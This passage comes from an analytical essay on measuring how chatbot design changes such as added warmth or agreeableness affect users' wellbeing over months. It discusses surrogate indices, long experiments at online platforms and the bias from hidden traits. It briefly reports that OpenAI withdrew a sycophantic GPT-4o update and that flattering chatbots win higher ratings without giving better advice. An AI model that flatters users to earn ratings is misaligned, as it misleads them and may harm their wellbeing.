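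Nobody measured what the update did to users' wellbeing months later, and a lasting average effect would have been hard to detect because the update was fully live for only a few days. The newspaper found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, but those cases weren't limited to this update and there was no comparison group. The metrics missed behaviour that the company considered harmful enough to withdraw the update. We can't use this episode to estimate how often good A/B results mislead, because companies don't publicly explain launches that went well despite similar doubts from testers.

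OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should reduce the effect of novelty, since the extra appeal of warmth in the trial by Kirk and colleagues had shrunk by more than half after 20 sessions. But a user can stay satisfied with a chatbot for months while seeing less of their friends.

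### When ratings are a good guide

Ratings are still useful. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. If an update makes a chatbot worse at reading spreadsheets or explaining a medical letter, users will be worse off, and ratings will probably fall because the same bad answers cause both the harm and the low ratings.

The users in these trials were also fairly discerning. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, they found warm chatbots more engaging but not more helpful, and their views on helpfulness stayed steady as the novelty wore off. They marked the warmest version down, so optimising for their ratings would not have made the chatbot as warm as possible. A colder chatbot is not necessarily kinder, either. Among people who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other levels of warmth.

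Helpfulness looks like the best of the three ratings in that trial, but it was less reliable in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, where participants discussing their own dilemmas rated the agreeable chatbot as more helpful. Flattery may affect ratings less when the question is narrower. In a separate experiment by the same team, 391 people had one conversation with an agreeable or neutral chatbot and then rated the support they got. The agreeable one scored much higher for recognising their strengths, but there was no detectable difference in practical advice and new perspectives.

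A firm could therefore get a cleaner measure of usefulness by asking users about the advice itself. But a change in warmth or agreeableness barely moves that measure, so an index built only on it would forecast roughly no effect, even if the new version slowly made people's friendships less satisfying.

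## Can a trial of a few weeks capture effects that build up over months?

If a new version of a chatbot gradually changes people's friendships, most of the change will come after a short trial has ended. Better surrogates can't fully solve this, because measurements from week two can't reflect what the chatbot does to users in month five.

The surrogate index suits treatments that end before anyone measures the surrogates. Once a training course or a newspaper discount ends, it can affect later outcomes only through what it has already changed, such as people's skills or habits, and good surrogates could in principle measure all of those changes. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments*, call this lingering influence the carryover effect. A permanent change also has a direct effect for as long as people are exposed to it. Sigerson and colleagues point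 out that this direct effect violates the classical surrogacy assumption by definition.

### Six months of exposure

Suppose that each month with the warmer version lowers users' wellbeing by 0.5 points, because they see a little less of their friends, and that each month they recover a fifth of any loss carried over from earlier months. The treated arm is then 0.5 points below the control arm after one month, 0.9 after two and 1.84 after six.

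| Month of exposure | Loss caused in that month | Loss remaining at the end of month six |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Total | | 1.84 |

A trial that ends after one month covers only the top row. The firm builds its index from data on users of the old version. Among them, someone who is 0.5 points worse off at the end of month one is 0.16 points worse off by month six, so the index predicts a loss of 0.16 points. That is correct for people who try the warmer version for a month and then go back, but people who keep it lose 11 times as much. The index makes this error even when there are no hidden traits.

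*Inferring the Long-Term Causal Effects of Long-Term Treatments from Short-Term Experiments* (Tran, Bibaut and Kallus, 2023) shows that this is a general problem. Even when its assumptions hold, a surrogate index estimates the effect of a treatment that stops when the surrogates are measured. In the paper's simulation of a streaming service, an index based on a short trial gave the same estimate whether subscribers had a change for one period or 120.

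Measuring the surrogates later would help. At the end of month five, the index in the example would predict a loss of 1.34 points, but by then the firm would have run most of a six-month trial.

### Why effects grow or fade

Real effects rarely build up this smoothly. Some of the early response is novelty. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, for example, the appeal of warmth faded over 20 sessions. Most experts in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop agreed that novelty effects are common, but they did not agree on how often these effects change a decision. One platform ignores the first few days of data, which would not be enough for a chatbot whose appeal fades over weeks.

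Habits can make an effect grow. In *Living with AI Companions*, people who used Character.AI more intensively at the start were using chatbots more for companionship a year later and sharing more personal information with them. Among the 331 people who kept using chatbots, the number who described them at least partly as companions rose from 173 to 217. The study had no control group, so changes in the chatbots could also explain the rise. Sigerson and colleagues report that a change in how social media content is ranked takes about a month to have half its eventual effect on the number of daily users. If the effect follows a smooth curve, a two-week trial would capture little more than a quarter of it.

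Chatbots may take even longer to displace human contact, because that depends on how other people respond. Ibrahim and colleagues found that after one conversation with an agreeable chatbot, people expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them, and were more likely to feel they had already talked the problem through enough. Their three-week study found no drop in time spent with others, but it was too short to show whether people would call their friends less after a few more months.

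Some users also leave, which ends their exposure. In the Character.AI study, the odds of continuing were nearly twice as high for each extra standard deviation of initial intensity. If half the users in the timeline example left after month one and recovered at the same rate as everyone else, the average loss at month six would be 1.0 points instead of 1.84. The firm would have to survey those who left too, because the warmer version might affect who stays.

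### Two weeks without AI assistants

The experiment by Zhao and colleagues gives some evidence of effects that develop over time. ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants for two weeks (the treatment group) or one day (the control group). A browser extension blocked 36 services, and participants reported on their social lives almost daily.

Blocking AI for two weeks reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations during the block, and by 0.16 two weeks after people could use AI again. The effect may not have grown, since the later estimate has a 95% interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.30. People who had gone two weeks without AI also felt more competent and more autonomous, each by 0.18 standard deviations. These two differences appeared only at the follow-up, so a study that ended with the blocking would have missed them.

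The gap in time spent socialising also widened, by 0.024 standard deviations a day. At that rate, it would exceed four standard deviations after six months, which isn't credible. The growth must slow at some point, but two weeks of data can't show when.

Loneliness fell more among people who had used ChatGPT for longer, while minutes of daily use made no difference. This would make sense if displacement builds up over years of use, but early adopters may differ from newer users in other ways.

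More people dropped out of the control group. In the treatment group, 86% answered the final survey of the two-week period, compared with 74% of the control group, perhaps because the treatment group could earn an $80 bonus for abstaining and the control group less than $6. Zhao and colleagues got similar results for that survey after reweighting for dropout, but reweighting can't correct for differences they didn't measure. Only 76% of the treatment group and 66% of the control group answered the follow-up. By then the treatment group still reported using AI less than the control group, though usage data from about half the participants showed no clear difference. So some of the lasting effect could come from the treatment group still using AI less.

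Giving up AI also differs from getting a warmer or colder chatbot. Some participants in Zhao and colleagues' study asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas because they couldn't ask ChatGPT. People given a warmer or colder chatbot could still ask it for both, so the firm can't use these results to estimate the effect of warmth.

### When people stop using an app but stay better

A benefit can last even as use falls. In *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026) studied 1,964 Mexican women with at least mild psychological distress. They gave a random half free access to Mindsurf, a mental health app with an AI chatbot. The control group got access six months later.

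| Time since access began | Treated women using the app that week | Effect on mental health (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 56% | +0.30 |
| 2 months | 36% | +0.30 |
| 6 months | 10% | +0.25 |

In the first week, 82% of the treated women had used the app. An index that took weekly use as a sign of benefit would have predicted that most of the improvement would disappear. Experts who forecast the results made a similar mistake. Their estimate that 33% of the women would be using the app at eight weeks was nearly right, but they predicted a benefit of only 0.12 standard deviations.

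After three months, Angelucci and colleagues randomly chose half of the treated women to keep full access for another three months. The rest kept only a mood diary. Longer access increased total use by 39%, or 68 minutes, but brought no detectable further improvement in mental health. Angelucci and colleagues suggest that the women learned useful techniques early and kept practising them without the app. Treated women did report more practices such as breathing exercises and regular sleep routines. We can't tell from the second experiment how much early use was needed, because most women had stopped using the app regularly before it began.

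The benefit also took a few weeks to peak. When asked about their mood in weekly messages, treated women were 10 percentage points more likely than the control group to choose a happy face in week one, and about 20 points more likely in weeks four to six. A one-week trial would therefore have understated the effect on mood, while a one-month trial would have given a good estimate of the effect on mental health at six months.

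Mindsurf was designed to teach skills, and the trial compared it with no app. A general chatbot that is only pleasant to talk to may have no lasting benefit once people stop using it. Harm can also outlast use, since a friendship that faded while someone was using an app doesn't necessarily recover when they delete it.

### Predicting one month at a time

Huang and colleagues propose a method for estimating the long-run effects of treatments that continue. The firm uses the trial to learn how a user's situation at the end of a period depends on their situation at the start and on which version of the chatbot they had during it. It then predicts one period at a time, using each prediction as the starting point for the next.

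In the timeline example, if D is the difference in wellbeing between the arms, then

D(next month) = 0.8 × D(this month) − 0.5

A one-month trial can supply both numbers without a separate observational data set. The firm gets the 0.5 by comparing treated and control users who started out alike, and the 0.8 by measuring how much of the initial difference in wellbeing between users in the same arm remains after a month. Starting from zero and applying the equation six times gives the correct answer, −1.84. With several surrogates, the firm needs an equation for each one.

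The method relies on its own versions of the surrogacy and comparability assumptions. The measurements at the end of each period must capture every way that earlier exposure affects later outcomes. The relation between one period and the next must also stay the same, so that what the firm learns in month one still applies in month five.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on two long experiments at WeChat, the Chinese messaging platform. Both measured how many days a week people used its search feature. In a seven-week experiment with 1.3 million users, the search box began to show apps that people had recently used. From two weeks of data, the method predicted an effect of 1.35 in week seven; the actual effect was 1.28. The ordinary surrogate index gave estimates that were far too low, as we'd expect if it left out the effect of continued exposure.

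The other experiment added trending topics to the search box and ran for 20 weeks with 3.6 million users. The effect did not clearly decline in the first seven weeks but fell steadily after week eight, and WeChat decided not to launch the feature. The method predicted the decline, but the published forecasts use at least eight weeks of data. With eight weeks, its average bias was 0.10, compared with 0.27 for a forecast that assumed a constant effect. But its mean squared error was about twice as large, because an error in one week's forecast carries over into the next.

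The WHO-5 wellbeing questionnaire covers the previous two weeks, so a four-week trial has room for only two separate periods. A chatbot firm would have to survey its users at the end of each one.

### How the chain can fail

This method can miss harm entirely when a chatbot displaces friendships slowly. Suppose the warmer version leads people to call their friends less, but the friends drift away only after three months. Wellbeing is unchanged after one month, so the firm estimates a monthly effect of zero and, by adding up the months, a six-month effect of zero. Measuring phone calls would not be enough, because the trial must also last long enough to show how fewer calls affect wellbeing.

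Hidden traits can bias the forecast even though the firm assigned the versions at random. Randomisation protects the 0.5 in the equation but not the 0.8, which comes from comparing users who started with different levels of wellbeing. Suppose 60% of the variation in wellbeing comes from permanent temperament, and the other 40% is temporary and halves each month. The firm would still see

0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8

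of people's initial differences persist after a month. But if losses caused by the chatbot are temporary, they also halve each month, and the true loss at month six is

0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.063 + 0.031 + 0.016 = 0.98 points

The firm would predict 1.84, nearly twice the true figure. A second month of data would help reveal the error, because the real loss would then be 0.75 points instead of the predicted 0.90. But detecting a difference of 0.15 points on the WHO-5 would take roughly 100,000 survey answers in each arm.

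Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't test their surrogacy assumption directly. They checked comparability by matching users who had the same surrogate values in different weeks. About 7% of the comparisons were significant at the 5% level, slightly more than chance would produce. This check covers only the weeks the firm has observed.

### Assuming that the present contains the past

Tran and colleagues use a similar idea from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. They describe each user by a state, meaning a set of current measurements, and assume that the next state depends only on the current one and the version in use. Under this assumption, called the Markov assumption, a user's history matters only if the current state records it.

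Suppose every user is either connected or isolated. Under the old version, 2% of connected users become isolated each month and 10% of isolated users reconnect, which keeps a sixth of all users isolated. The warmer version raises the monthly rate of becoming isolated from 2% to 4%. The isolated share then rises from 16.7% to 18.3% after one month and 23.8% after six. If isolated users score 20 points lower on the WHO-5, the average score has fallen by 0.3 points after one month and 1.4 after six.

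This forecast could be wrong if someone who became isolated last week can reconnect more easily than someone who has been isolated for years. The trial's 10% figure would come mostly from long-isolated people, so the forecast would exaggerate the harm to newly isolated ones. The firm could fix this by including the length of isolation in the state, if it knew that the length mattered.

With many measurements, following every possible path becomes impractical. Tran and colleagues instead estimate the value of being in each state with a given version:

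value now = expected outcome this period + γ × expected value next period

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later periods less weight. After rescaling, the result is a weighted average of wellbeing over the whole future, so a firm using this method must replace its month-six outcome with that average. The method also assumes that the rules for moving between states don't change over time in ways that affect the two arms differently. It still works if a gloomy winter affects both arms equally. If warmth loses its appeal after 20 conversations, the method works only if the state records how many conversations people have had and the trial includes enough long-term users of the warmer version.

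In the streaming simulation, Tran and colleagues generated data that fit their assumptions, and the method recovered the true effect of a permanent change from only two periods of data. When they hid a state that influenced subscribers' later behaviour, the estimates became severely biased and understated the effect. In the wellbeing example, hidden temperament made the firm overstate the loss, so the direction of the error isn't predictable in general.

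A short trial may also include too few people in the states that become important later. *Semiparametric Double Reinforcement Learning with Applications to Long-Term Causal Inference* (2025) warns that forecasts then rely on extrapolation. After six months, the warmer version might produce many users who chat for three hours a day and rarely see anyone. If hardly any trial participants are like that after two weeks, the firm has little evidence about what happens to such users next.

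When general methods don't observe every relevant state, the variance of their estimates usually grows exponentially with the length of the forecast, according to *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* (2026).

### Which six-month effect?

All these methods assume that the warmer version is the same thing in month six as in month one. At OpenAI's pace of updates, a firm would replace its model twice in that time. Sigerson and colleagues suggest treating such cases as sequences of treatments. Write M1, M2 and M3 for the three models. The effect of keeping the chatbot warm is then

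E[Y(warm M1, warm M2, warm M3)] − E[Y(ordinary M1, ordinary M2, ordinary M3)]

The firm may have to decide whether to launch before M2 and M3 exist. It could estimate the effect of warmth as though M1 would stay in place for six months, but no user will have M1 for that long. The same instruction to be friendly might also make M2 much warmer than M1.

In the timeline example, suppose the firm replaces the model every two months. If warmth lowers wellbeing by 0.5 points a month with M1, by 0.25 with M2 and not at all with M3, the loss at month six is 0.66 points instead of 1.84. Even with a perfect analysis of a trial on M1, the firm couldn't learn how warmth will affect wellbeing with M2 and M3.

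Launching a warm M1 may also change later models. If the firm trains M2 on ratings from users of the warm M1, M2 may differ from the one the firm would have trained on ratings of the ordinary version, and the two sequences of models would then differ in more than warmth. A long trial that keeps a control group on the ordinary version doesn't fully solve this problem if both groups later receive models trained on everyone's ratings.

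The firm could instead narrow its question to how people are doing at six months if they have the warmer M1 for ten weeks and everyone then gets the same M2. This treatment has a definite end, so a surrogate index could be suitable if the firm measures the surrogates at the end of the ten weeks. The firm would also need observational data from people who used something like M2 in the months that followed.

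## What have long experiments on other online platforms shown?

For years, other online platforms have used short trials to predict long-run results, and they have kept some experiments going long enough to check the predictions. The early effects were usually in the same direction as the long-run ones. But the outcomes were measures such as viewing and daily visits, which the platforms' servers count automatically.

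The most encouraging evidence comes from Netflix. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, 2023) reanalysed 200 experiments that tested 1,098 versions of the company's personalisation algorithms for at least 63 days. They used the first 14 days of a daily metric to predict each member's average over all 63 days, then compared the predicted effects with the measured ones. About 95% of the time, both led to the same conclusion about whether a version was significantly better than the existing one, significantly worse or neither.

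The 95% figure is less impressive than it sounds. About 79% of the two-month results were not statistically significant, so always predicting "no clear effect" would have been right that often. The figure also seems slightly too high. Only 13.5% of the two-week predictions were significant, compared with 21% of the two-month results, so the two could have agreed at most 92.5% of the time.

The predictions identified 65% (the recall) of the versions worth launching, meaning those with a significant benefit at two months. Of the versions Netflix would have launched based on the predictions, 79% (the precision) had such a benefit. So for every 100 versions worth launching, Netflix would have launched 65, missed 35 and launched about 17 others without a clear benefit, none of them significantly harmful.

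Two-week experiments may be worthwhile even though they miss a third of the good versions. Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix would need about 53% more experiments to make up for the missed versions, while two-week experiments could let it run up to four times as many. This assumes that extra experiments take few resources and that the benefits of different changes add up.

The predicted and measured effects were also about equal on average, even when the researchers had learned the index only from members' behaviour before the experiment, so confounding caused little visible bias. But the index had a considerable advantage because the first 14 days made up 22% of the outcome. Even if a version's effect had disappeared on day 15, the effect on the two-month average would still have been 22% of its original size, with the same sign.

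### Why platforms trust early results

An index like Netflix's uses an auto-surrogate, which is the short-term value of the long-run outcome. The experts from 15 platforms in the August 2026 paper by Sigerson and colleagues broadly agreed that a single auto-surrogate is often hard to improve on. But the experts mostly judged surrogates by whether they led to the right decision, which can happen even when the estimated size of the effect is far from the true one. When Pinterest tested notification badges, for example, the effect on daily users fell from 7% to 2.5% over time, so the early result had the right sign but was nearly three times too large.

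Most of the experts were not very worried about effects changing sign. They thought published examples make reversals look more common than they are, because reversals are more interesting to read about. Researchers at Microsoft could not find any experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction.

This is good evidence about ordinary product changes, but Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence on how effects develop over time is scarce. Platforms usually end an experiment early if the effect is very large in either direction, and they reserve their longest experiments for the most important changes. They end experiments on obviously bad changes especially early, so they know less about whether an early harm would have grown or faded.

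### When early results reversed

The best-known reversals involve changes that attract attention but give people little in return. Analytics at Meta's *Notifications* (2023) describes an experiment in which Facebook sent some users only a few notifications. They used Facebook less at first, but their use slowly recovered, and after a year they were using it more than people who got the usual number. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), a review by Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, describes two more cases. It draws on a workshop with staff from seven platforms and on internal Facebook documents.

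| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sends fewer notifications | Less use at first | More use after a year |
| Facebook removes some quality rules from its ranking | About 0.4% more posts seen after one month | Less activity after two years |
| YouTube ranks tabloid-style videos lower | 0.5% less watch time after three weeks | More watch time after three months |

In the second experiment, the rules against clickbait and ad-heavy pages made the most difference. A two-week trial would have favoured dropping those rules and keeping the usual high volume of notifications and the tabloid-style videos.

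Microsoft found something similar when it deliberately made Bing's search results less relevant. People worked harder at refining their searches to complete the same task, but they gradually lost confidence and came back less often. A chatbot that needs three attempts to answer a question will also get more messages at first.

Reversals may be rare across all experiments but still fairly common among the changes that matter here. The experts named changes to content quality as one of the main exceptions, along with some pricing experiments and games that push players to spend so much that they leave. Making a chatbot more agreeable seems closer to clickbait than to a typical Netflix experiment, because users can like the chatbot more without getting better advice. I would therefore not apply the experts' reassurance to changes in warmth or agreeableness without separate evidence.

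These platforms also discovered their mistakes because people eventually used the product less. A chatbot that slowly makes people's friendships less satisfying might keep its users or even gain some, so a firm could track usage for two years without seeing a reversal.

### Twenty-one months of advertisements

The Pandora experiment shows how long an effect can take to develop, even when its direction stays the same. The music service randomly assigned almost 35 million listeners to hear different numbers of advertisements between June 2014 and April 2016 (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*). Each listener stayed in the same group for all 21 months. The group averages ranged from 2.7 to 5.0 advertisements an hour.

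In Pandora's long experiment, each extra advertisement per hour reduced listening in the final month by 2.1%. The effect grew for 12 to 15 months before levelling off at about three times its one-month size. Pandora could have estimated the long-run effect by multiplying the one-month result by three, but it needed the long experiment to know that three was the right multiplier.

The right multiplier also depends on the outcome. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users. The effect on listening took over a year to stabilise, as it had in the earlier experiment, but the effect on paid subscriptions took less than six months.

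Pandora showed groups of listeners different numbers of advertisements throughout its experiment, so the effect had time to grow. By contrast, *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) found that the large effects of podcast recommendations in a shorter Spotify experiment shrank quickly, and sometimes disappeared, after the trial ended.

Goli and colleagues also tested whether Pandora could have learned the same thing without an experiment. They applied the usual methods for observational data to the 18 million listeners in the control group, who heard different numbers of advertisements for ordinary commercial reasons.

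| Method | Change in listening hours per extra advertisement an hour |
|---|---|
| Randomised experiment | −2.1% |
| Comparing different listeners | −3.5% |
| Also adjusting for past use, age and postcode | −6.3% |
| Using differences in advertisers' demand by age and city | −11.5% |
| Comparing listeners with themselves 20 months apart | −6.6% |

All four observational estimates are too large, and adjusting the simple comparison for more characteristics made it less accurate. One likely reason is that advertisers limit how often the same person hears their advertisement. Someone who listens all day runs out of eligible advertisements and hears fewer per hour. An analyst could therefore wrongly conclude that hearing fewer advertisements caused that person to listen more.

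The firm also could not have corrected the estimates by assuming that such methods always overestimate effects. The simple comparison showed a 1.1% fall in the number of days people listened, but the true fall was 1.9%.

In the experiment, each extra advertisement per hour raised the share of listeners who paid for the ad-free version by 0.14 percentage points. The observational data wrongly suggested that more advertisements would reduce subscriptions, which was plausible because people who find the free service annoying may never get attached enough to pay for it.

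These methods estimated the effect of advertisements directly, whereas a surrogate index estimates how a surrogate relates to a later outcome. But both rely on comparing people who differ in ways the data don't record. An index based on listening time could also have got the subscription result wrong. Extra advertisements reduced listening but increased subscriptions, so if people who listen more are normally more likely to subscribe, the index would have predicted fewer subscriptions.

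### From viewing hours to wellbeing

Netflix gets a new value of its metric for every member each day without asking them anything. An auto-surrogate for wellbeing (an early value of the long-term measure) would be something like the WHO-5 score at week four, which a chatbot firm can get only by asking users. A two-week trial would therefore give the firm one score from each user willing to answer, while Netflix would get 14 daily values from every member.

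A firm that uses message counts instead is not using an auto-surrogate, and the Netflix result is not evidence that extra messages are good for people.

Chatbot firms will be strongly tempted to use message counts because they respond quickly to design changes. *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) found a trade-off between how sensitive a short-term metric is and how well it detects changes in the long-term outcome. The paper proposes choosing metrics that do reasonably well on both, but a firm can only judge how well a metric detects long-term changes if it has measured the long-term outcome in some experiments.

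Platforms that have measured wellbeing have found it very hard to change. Cunningham and colleagues report that even large changes to what people see in their feeds typically move broad measures such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations (about one point on the WHO-5) after one to six months.

In 2018, Facebook changed its ranking to favour "meaningful social interactions", such as conversations between friends. One test found a 0.5% increase in the number of people reporting the highest satisfaction with the product. But a Facebook survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general wellbeing between users who had the changes and a group who had gone without them for six months. If the two groups were equally large, the survey's margin of error was only about a quarter of a point on the WHO-5 wellbeing scale, so any average gain in wellbeing was tiny.

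This doesn't show that platforms have no effect on wellbeing. The ranking changes may have been too small compared with everything else on Facebook, or may have affected only some people. These experiments also can't detect effects that reach everyone at once, such as a change in what publishers write.

One platform in the same review advised that "a narrow scope works". Platforms have reduced specific bad experiences, such as unwanted contact from strangers, much more easily than they have raised general wellbeing. Instagram found that hiding like counts reduced negative comparisons with other people by 2% without changing general wellbeing. For a chatbot, dependence or satisfaction with friendships might also change before the WHO-5, which is another reason to estimate those effects separately.

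A week-four wellbeing score still seems the best starting point, since it at least measures the outcome of interest. It would have worked well for the Mexican mental health app, but it would not have captured the gains in competence and autonomy that appeared only after the two-week block on AI assistants ended.

### Learning the index from past experiments

A firm that has run many randomised experiments can learn the index from them instead of from logs. The experts in the workshop agreed that this is better when possible. The firm needs to know how much the design change in each past experiment affected the surrogate and how much it affected the long-run outcome. It plots the long-run effects against the surrogate effects, with a point for each experiment, and uses the slope to predict the long-run effect in a new experiment.

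In the earlier linear model, each unit of engagement raises wellbeing by 0.10, but the slope in the logs is −0.15 because lonely people chat more. A past experiment that raised engagement by 0.05 units would have raised wellbeing by 0.005, and one that lowered engagement by 0.03 would have lowered wellbeing by 0.003. If we plot each experiment's effect on wellbeing against its effect on engagement, the points lie on a line with the correct slope of 0.10. Loneliness doesn't distort this slope because each experiment assigned users to versions at random. Economists call an experiment used this way an instrument.

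In practice, the firm only has estimates of these effects. In a small experiment, chance may put a few more lonely people in the treated arm. Those users will chat more and feel worse, so the design will seem to have raised engagement and harmed wellbeing, even if it did neither. Across many small experiments, these chance imbalances reproduce the slope between engagement and wellbeing found in the logs.

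Suppose that true effects on engagement vary across past experiments with a variance of 0.002, which means that a typical change moves engagement by about 0.045 units. With n users in each arm, the chance error in each estimated effect has a variance of 4/n. If the firm simply fits a line through the estimates, it gets a mixture of the two slopes:

naive slope = w × 0.10 + (1 − w) × (−0.15)

where w = 0.002 / (0.002 + 4/n) is the share of the variation in estimated effects that is real.

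| Users per arm | Share of variation that is real (w) | Naive slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 33% | −0.067 |
| 3,000 | 60% | 0.000 |
| 10,000 | 83% | +0.058 |
| 100,000 | 98% | +0.095 |

With 1,000 users per arm, the slope has the wrong sign even though every experiment was perfectly randomised. Bibaut and colleagues explain in their 2023 paper on imperfect surrogates that adding more experiments of the same size does not remove the bias, because each one brings its own chance errors. A firm can see the problem by reshuffling which users count as treated in its old experiments. All true effects are then zero, but the plot will still show a clear slope.

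Chance errors also distort the relationship between short-term and long-term effects in much larger experiments. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Chou and colleagues, 2024) plots effects on a short-term metric and a long-term metric across 96 comparisons at Netflix. The slope was about 50% steeper when each experiment was cut down to a million users than with 15 million. The two metrics are positively correlated among Netflix members, so chance errors exaggerated the relationship instead of reversing it.

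### Removing the bias

One remedy is sample splitting. The firm randomly divides the users in each past experiment into two halves and estimates the effects separately in each. A design change has the same true effect in both halves, but an accidental surplus of lonely people in one half makes a surplus in the other no more likely. The firm can then calculate

slope = average of (effect on S in half 1 × effect on Y in half 2) / average of (effect on S in half 1 × effect on S in half 2)

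Over many experiments, the chance errors cancel out of both averages. In the example, the numerator tends towards 0.0002 and the denominator towards 0.002, which gives the correct slope of 0.10. The firm can also swap the roles of the two halves and combine the results to waste less data.

Alternatively, the firm can estimate the chance errors and subtract them. With 1,000 users per arm, the estimated effects on engagement have a variance of 0.006, and their covariance with the estimated effects on wellbeing is −0.0004. From the differences between users within each arm, the firm can work out that chance contributes 0.004 to the variance and −0.0006 to the covariance. Removing these amounts leaves

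(−0.0004 + 0.0006) / (0.006 − 0.004) = 0.10

At Netflix, this correction reduced the typical error in the estimated covariance by about 63%, and the company uses it to develop its short-term metrics. If the variation between users is about the same in every experiment, the calculation needs only summary figures from each one.

Neither remedy accounts for direct effects, which bypass the surrogate. The slope is still correct if a design's direct effect is unrelated to its effect on the surrogate. This condition is called INSIDE ("instrument strength independent of direct effect") and comes from research that uses genetic differences as natural experiments. Bibaut and colleagues also tested an estimator that is more precise when there are no direct effects but can be badly biased when there are some.

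Suppose half of a firm's past experiments changed the chatbot's speed, which affects wellbeing only through engagement. The other half made it warmer or colder, and warmth also leads people to see less of their friends. For each unit by which warmth raises engagement, this direct effect lowers wellbeing by 0.30. The true slopes are then

- speed: +0.10
- warmth: 0.10 − 0.30 = −0.20

If effects on engagement vary equally in both halves, a line fitted to all the experiments has a slope of −0.05. The line predicts the wrong sign for the effect of a faster chatbot and a quarter of the true harm from a warmer one.

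A line fitted only to the warmth experiments would correctly predict the effect of a new warmth change, because it includes the usual loss of time with friends. It would fail for a new kind of warmth that affected friendships differently. Sigerson and colleagues report that indices generally work well only for experiments of the same class, and that using an index from notification experiments to judge a ranking change could be very misleading. One expert warned that firms can make an early measure stop predicting a later outcome by exploiting the relationship between them. If activity on day 7 has predicted activity on day 60, a team could raise day 7 activity by sending everybody a notification that day, without making them more likely to return later.

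Even when the INSIDE condition holds, the index predicts only the part of the effect that passes through the surrogate. If the warmer version also has an unusual direct effect, the firm won't detect it.

The method also works only if the surrogate affects people in roughly the same way, whatever their hidden traits. In the earlier example, extra chatting helped people who had company and harmed isolated people. The slope from past experiments would then depend on which group responded to the old designs, and a new version might mainly attract the other group.

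### Are there enough chatbot experiments?

To learn an index this way, a firm needs at least as many long experiments as it has surrogates. If its surrogates are messages, dependence and time with friends, it needs at least three experiments, and they must affect the surrogates in different combinations. The experts said that many platforms have too few suitable experiments even for outcomes they record automatically.

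For wellbeing, a firm would need roughly 2,400 experiments with 1,000 users per arm to estimate the slope of 0.10 to within about 0.10 either way, which would barely distinguish it from zero. This assumes the same linear model, with one surrogate, no direct effects and sample splitting. The experiments would require 4.8 million answers to a wellbeing survey at month six. With 100,000 users per arm, about five experiments would be enough, but they would still require a million answers. Each experiment provides very little information because the typical change in the example affects wellbeing by less than a tenth of a WHO-5 point.

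Experiments that test larger product changes would help a lot. If typical effects on engagement were ten times as large, five experiments with 1,000 users per arm would give about the same precision. Larger changes would also be more relevant to the firm's decision, because the warmer version in the linear model raises engagement by 0.2 units, more than four times the typical effect in the example. A line fitted to ordinary product changes would have to hold far beyond most of the data.

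The published chatbot trials don't provide this evidence. Those that varied a chatbot's warmth, agreeableness or voice were too short, and the six-month Mexican trial compared an app with no app rather than comparing different designs.

The four-week British trial of warm and cold chatbots also gives a reason not to pool all the available trials. Warmth raised liking for the chatbot without changing emotional health, so the slope (the change in emotional health per point of liking) was about zero. Emotional topics raised liking but lowered emotional health, with a slope of about −0.03 standard deviations per point. The margins of error are just wide enough that the two slopes could be equal, but a simpler explanation is that the topic affects people in ways unrelated to how much they like the chatbot.

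A large chatbot firm could build its own collection of long experiments by leaving a random group of users on the old version after each major change and surveying both groups six months later. It would also have to keep some unpopular versions running, or it would learn only from changes that looked good early on. The most harmful designs would always be underrepresented, because the firm would have to stop any version that seemed to be hurting people.

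In the meantime, a firm with some long-run survey answers doesn't have to choose between them and its short-term metrics. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) proposes a weighted average:

score = a × estimated effect on the short-term metric + (1 − a) × estimated effect on the long-run outcome

The weight a should be higher when true effects on the two measures were more strongly correlated in past experiments. In simulations, blending the measures led to better decisions than relying on either alone. But for wellbeing, a firm with no past long experiments would have to guess the weight.

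## Can extra measurements correct for hidden traits?

Most chatbot firms have too few long experiments to learn an index from them. They could instead try to correct the slope they estimate from their logs by measuring the trait that distorts it. In the earlier linear example, that trait is loneliness, which makes the estimated slope −0.15 when engagement's true effect on wellbeing is +0.10.

### One questionnaire, then two

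The simplest remedy is to ask people how lonely they are before measuring their engagement, then compare people with the same score. Suppose the score is

W = U + noise

where the noise has a variance of 1, like loneliness itself. Among people with the same score, heavier users are still lonelier on average, because their chatting reveals some of the loneliness that the questionnaire misses. Engagement and the questionnaire are equally noisy measurements of loneliness here, so the best guess of someone's loneliness is (S + W)/3. The slope becomes

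0.10 − 0.5 × 1/3 = −0.067

which still has the wrong sign. More questionnaires of the same quality help only slowly. If the firm adds k of them as ordinary control variables, the slope is 0.10 − 0.5/(k + 2). It takes three questionnaires to bring the slope up to zero and eight to reach +0.05.

A single extra questionnaire, Z, is enough if the firm uses it differently. Suppose Z also equals loneliness plus noise of variance 1, with noise that is unrelated to everything else.

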